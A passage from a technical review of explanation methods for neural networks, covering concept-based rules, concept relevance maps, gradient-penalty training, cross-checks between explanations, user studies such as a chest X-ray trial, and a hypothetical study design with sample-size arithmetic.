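| Synthetic, ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.3 | 93.3 | 99.7 |
| Bees, ResNet-50 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 87.8 |
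| Bees, ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.7 | 96.4 | 85.8 |
| Bees, Swin-B | 99.7 | 97.7 | 98.2 |

The rise from 39.0% to 85.3% is an impressive correction of a weak classifier, but it is a gain in accuracy, not fidelity. The rules and the classifier can both be right on at most 39.0% of the images and both be wrong on at most 14.7%, so they agree on at most 53.7%. The rules are therefore a poor description of what this classifier does. The paper states that FLUENT interprets the evidence in an expert's terms and does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning.

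On the bees, the rules did worse than the label classifier for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. Errors in the concepts pass directly into the rules. In the synthetic test, two versions of ConvNeXt V2-L each classified more than 94% of images correctly, but the version with 93.3% concept accuracy led to the right rule 93.7% of the time, and the version with 56.9% only 54.0% of the time. Users can't rely on the reported confidence to spot wrong rules. ConvNeXt V2-L had an average confidence of 0.967 on the bees even though only 85.8% of its rules were right. The bee figures may also be too favourable, because the team estimated error rates partly from the photographs it used for the test.

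FLUENT's concept classifiers run beside the label classifier, so a concept can be correct but irrelevant to the answer. A concept bottleneck would at least force the network to compute its answer from the concepts, apart from any leakage. The combination is best suited to teaching someone how an expert would identify the bee. An auditor would also have to test whether changing the concept changes the network's answer.

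### Salience maps for one concept at a time

A salience map can mark a bird's head without showing whether the network used its colour or its shape. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a separate map for each concept. Its method, CRP, builds on LRP, which passes the network's output backwards through the layers and gives each unit a share according to its contribution. CRP keeps only the share that flows through a group of units representing a concept, then continues back to the pixels. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) describes this step as a filter on the backward pass.

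In a simple version for the lending network, the score of 1.0 splits into 0.6 for the internal unit h and 0.4 for the account. Passing h's share back equally gives the full map (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If we keep only the part that went through h, the map for "has some assured means of repayment" is (0.3, 0.3, 0). A reader can see which features belong to the concept and that it contributed 0.6. The map still does not show that either feature alone would have been enough, because the backward pass still splits h's share equally between them.

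Achtibat and colleagues find out what a unit represents by collecting the images in which it contributed most to a prediction. They prefer these to the images that activate it most, because a unit can be highly active without affecting the prediction. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, the ordinary map mainly marked the head. The concept maps also showed that a dotted texture on the body was the feature most important to the prediction, and that the important features on the head were a red spot and black eyes.

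*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) finds the concepts automatically. It takes crops of images that the network assigned to one class, records a layer's activity for each crop, and uses non-negative matrix factorisation to split that activity into a few concepts. It then estimates how much each concept affects the output and maps where it occurs. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT's maps highlighted the concepts "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in pictures of people using shovels.

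Colin and colleagues had suggested that salience maps fail because they show which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not what the model detects there. Fel and colleagues used their method to test CRAFT with people, and found that it significantly improved people's predictions in two of the three scenarios. This supports the suggestion, although the third scenario shows that adding concepts is not always enough.

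The main new source of error is the concept's name. Achtibat and colleagues chose names such as "black eyes" by looking at example images, which they admit was subjective. If the unit responds to any small dark circle, an accurate map labeled "black eyes" will mislead people about other pictures.

Omitting a concept can also make an explanation wrong. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) score a concept by its probability of sufficiency, which is how often adding the concept would produce the outcome in cases that lack both. In the lending model, adding a salary turns every such refusal into an approval, so the salary scores 1. The guarantor also scores 1 and the account 0, which matches the rule "approve if a or b". But suppose the list of concepts omits guarantors, and everyone in the bank's records who has an account also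 has a guarantor. A generator that learned from those records would add a guarantor whenever it added an account, so the account would wrongly score 1. Bjøru and colleagues therefore stress that people must interpret an explanation under the same assumptions that produced it.

### Training a network not to use marked inputs

Explanations can also change the network. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked people to mark inputs that should not matter, then trained the network with this loss:

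loss = prediction error + λ₁ Σ (A · slope)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

A is 1 for each marked input and 0 for all others. The slope measures how sharply the sum of the logarithms of the network's output probabilities changes with each input. The middle term is therefore large when the network is sensitive to inputs it should ignore. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ. The team chose λ₁ so that the middle term was about as large as the prediction error, because a much larger λ₁ left the network no better than guessing.

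They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of training images correctly but only 55% of test images. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on ordinary digits. The networks were tiny by current standards, with two internal layers of 50 and 30 units.

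This combination can show that the network used the inputs the map marked, because penalising those inputs changed its behaviour in the expected way. It can also show that the data support several rules. In another experiment, an image's class could be determined equally well from its corner pixels or from three pixels at the top. The network always learned the corner rule until the team penalised the corners, which made it learn the other rule. This normally required marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training step included some of them. When nobody knows which inputs to mark, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks, penalising each for relying on the inputs that the previous ones used, and let an expert choose among them.

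This training can fail if either the person's marks or the gradients are wrong. If a person marks a relevant input as irrelevant, the network learns to ignore a good reason. If the gradient doesn't show that the network depends on an input, the penalty can't correct it. Suppose a lending network's score rises by 0.4 as the account input goes from 0 to 1, but the whole rise happens between 0.4 and 0.6. The bank's records contain only 0 and 1, where the slope is 0, so the penalty is zero and the network continues to use the account. A gradient map made after training would also wrongly suggest that the network ignores the account. Ross and colleagues avoided relying on such maps by testing accuracy on images with random squares.

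### Checking one explanation against another

Ross and colleagues also provide an early cross-check. They trained a network on records that joined measurements of irises with measurements from breast cancer patients. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the four iris measurements, so it had been using them. A gradient map marked the iris measurements as important, but LIME identified only one important feature, from the cancer data. The disagreement alone was not enough to tell which method was wrong, but the fall in accuracy showed that LIME had missed measurements the network used.

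A similar procedure can check a written reason. The tester lists the features mentioned in the reason, makes a salience map for the same decision, and compares the two. If they disagree, the tester changes the disputed feature and runs the network again. This would expose the faulty lending network that approves anyone with an account but outputs the reason "because of the salary". An occlusion map of its decision marks the account, which contradicts the written reason. The map alone would not have shown that customers were receiving a false reason.

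The map and the sentence must address the same claim. For an applicant with all three features, the lending model's occlusion map gives the salary a score of 0, even though "a salary is enough for approval" is true. Agreement between them can also mislead, especially if both explanations start from the same mistaken prediction.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit from seeing both kinds of explanation. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge an AI system's suggestions about chest X-rays, and 70% of the suggestions were correct. Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a salience map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The written explanations described signs of the suggested condition. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was.

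Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the map. Yet participants ranked text best, at an average of 1.85 out of 4, compared with 2.05 for both, 2.98 for no explanation and 3.11 for the map.

The combination did best when a right suggestion came with a more correct explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a less correct one. In those cases, accuracy with text and map together was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 higher than with text alone and 4.5 higher than with the map alone. A doctor in a clinic can't select those cases without knowing whether the suggestion is right. In the other cases, maps and combined explanations both tended to make people less accurate.

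The text and the map also shared a source of error. The system wrote its text to fit the condition it had already predicted, and the map explained the same image network. A wrong prediction could therefore produce a description and a highlighted region that supported each other. Kayser and colleagues measured whether the explanations helped people judge the X-rays, but not whether the text was faithful to the network.

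Participants also spent longer on cases with more explanation, averaging 36.0 seconds with no explanation, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The extra time could explain part of the advantage of both over no explanation, but it is unlikely to explain the advantage of both over text alone, since those times are almost equal.

The trojan experiments of Casper and colleagues had a similar difficulty. People found planted triggers most often when they saw images from all nine synthesis tools, but they also saw nine times as many images as people who used a single tool, and their lead over the best single tool was not statistically significant. All nine tools produce the same kind of explanation, so the result provides little evidence about combining different kinds. A better single tool can also compete with a combination. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024)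 gives the earlier study's success rate as 49% and reports that an entry using an improved version of one synthesis method set a new record.

### An illustrative study of whether a combination helps

In a hypothetical study, a research team trains 40 copies of a bank's lending network. In 20 of them, it plants a fault that makes the network approve any application with a certain branch's stamp. It trains the other 20 on applications where the stamp appears at random. The team adds and removes the stamp to confirm that each copy behaves as intended.

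The team randomly assigns participants to four groups, which see the same example decisions from the same networks. One group also sees rules, another sees salience maps, another sees both, and the last sees neither. The team doesn't tell any participants about the stamp. Everyone has two minutes to study each network, so the group with both kinds of explanation must divide its time between them. The team then removes the explanations and asks each participant to predict 40 new decisions, half of them on applications where the planted fault would change the outcome.

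Before the study starts, the team publishes its main measure, the share of correct predictions, and its main comparison, which is between both explanations and the better single one. Suppose these are the results:

| Group | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Neither | 55% |
| Salience maps | 60% |
| Rules | 65% |
| Both | 68% |

A paper that compared only the first and last rows would report a gain of 13 points. But the rules alone account for 10 of those points, and adding maps contributes the other 3. If the two gains added up, the group with both would reach 55 + 5 + 10 = 70%. The actual result of 68% is slightly lower, which suggests that the explanations partly repeat each other or compete for time.

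The comparison with the better part needs many more people. A standard formula for the number of participants in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ difference)²

where s is how much individual scores typically vary. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. If s is 10 points, detecting a 13-point gain takes about 10 people per group, but detecting a 3-point gain takes about 175, or 700 in total. The analysis should also allow for differences between networks as well as between people, much as Kayser and colleagues allowed for differences between X-rays.

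Two more groups could test how errors pass from one explanation to the other. One would see only rules taken from a different network, and the other would see the same wrong rules with the correct maps. If people can use the maps to check the rules, the second group should make fewer mistakes. If both groups make the same mistakes, the maps are not working as a check, even if participants say that having two explanations made them more confident.
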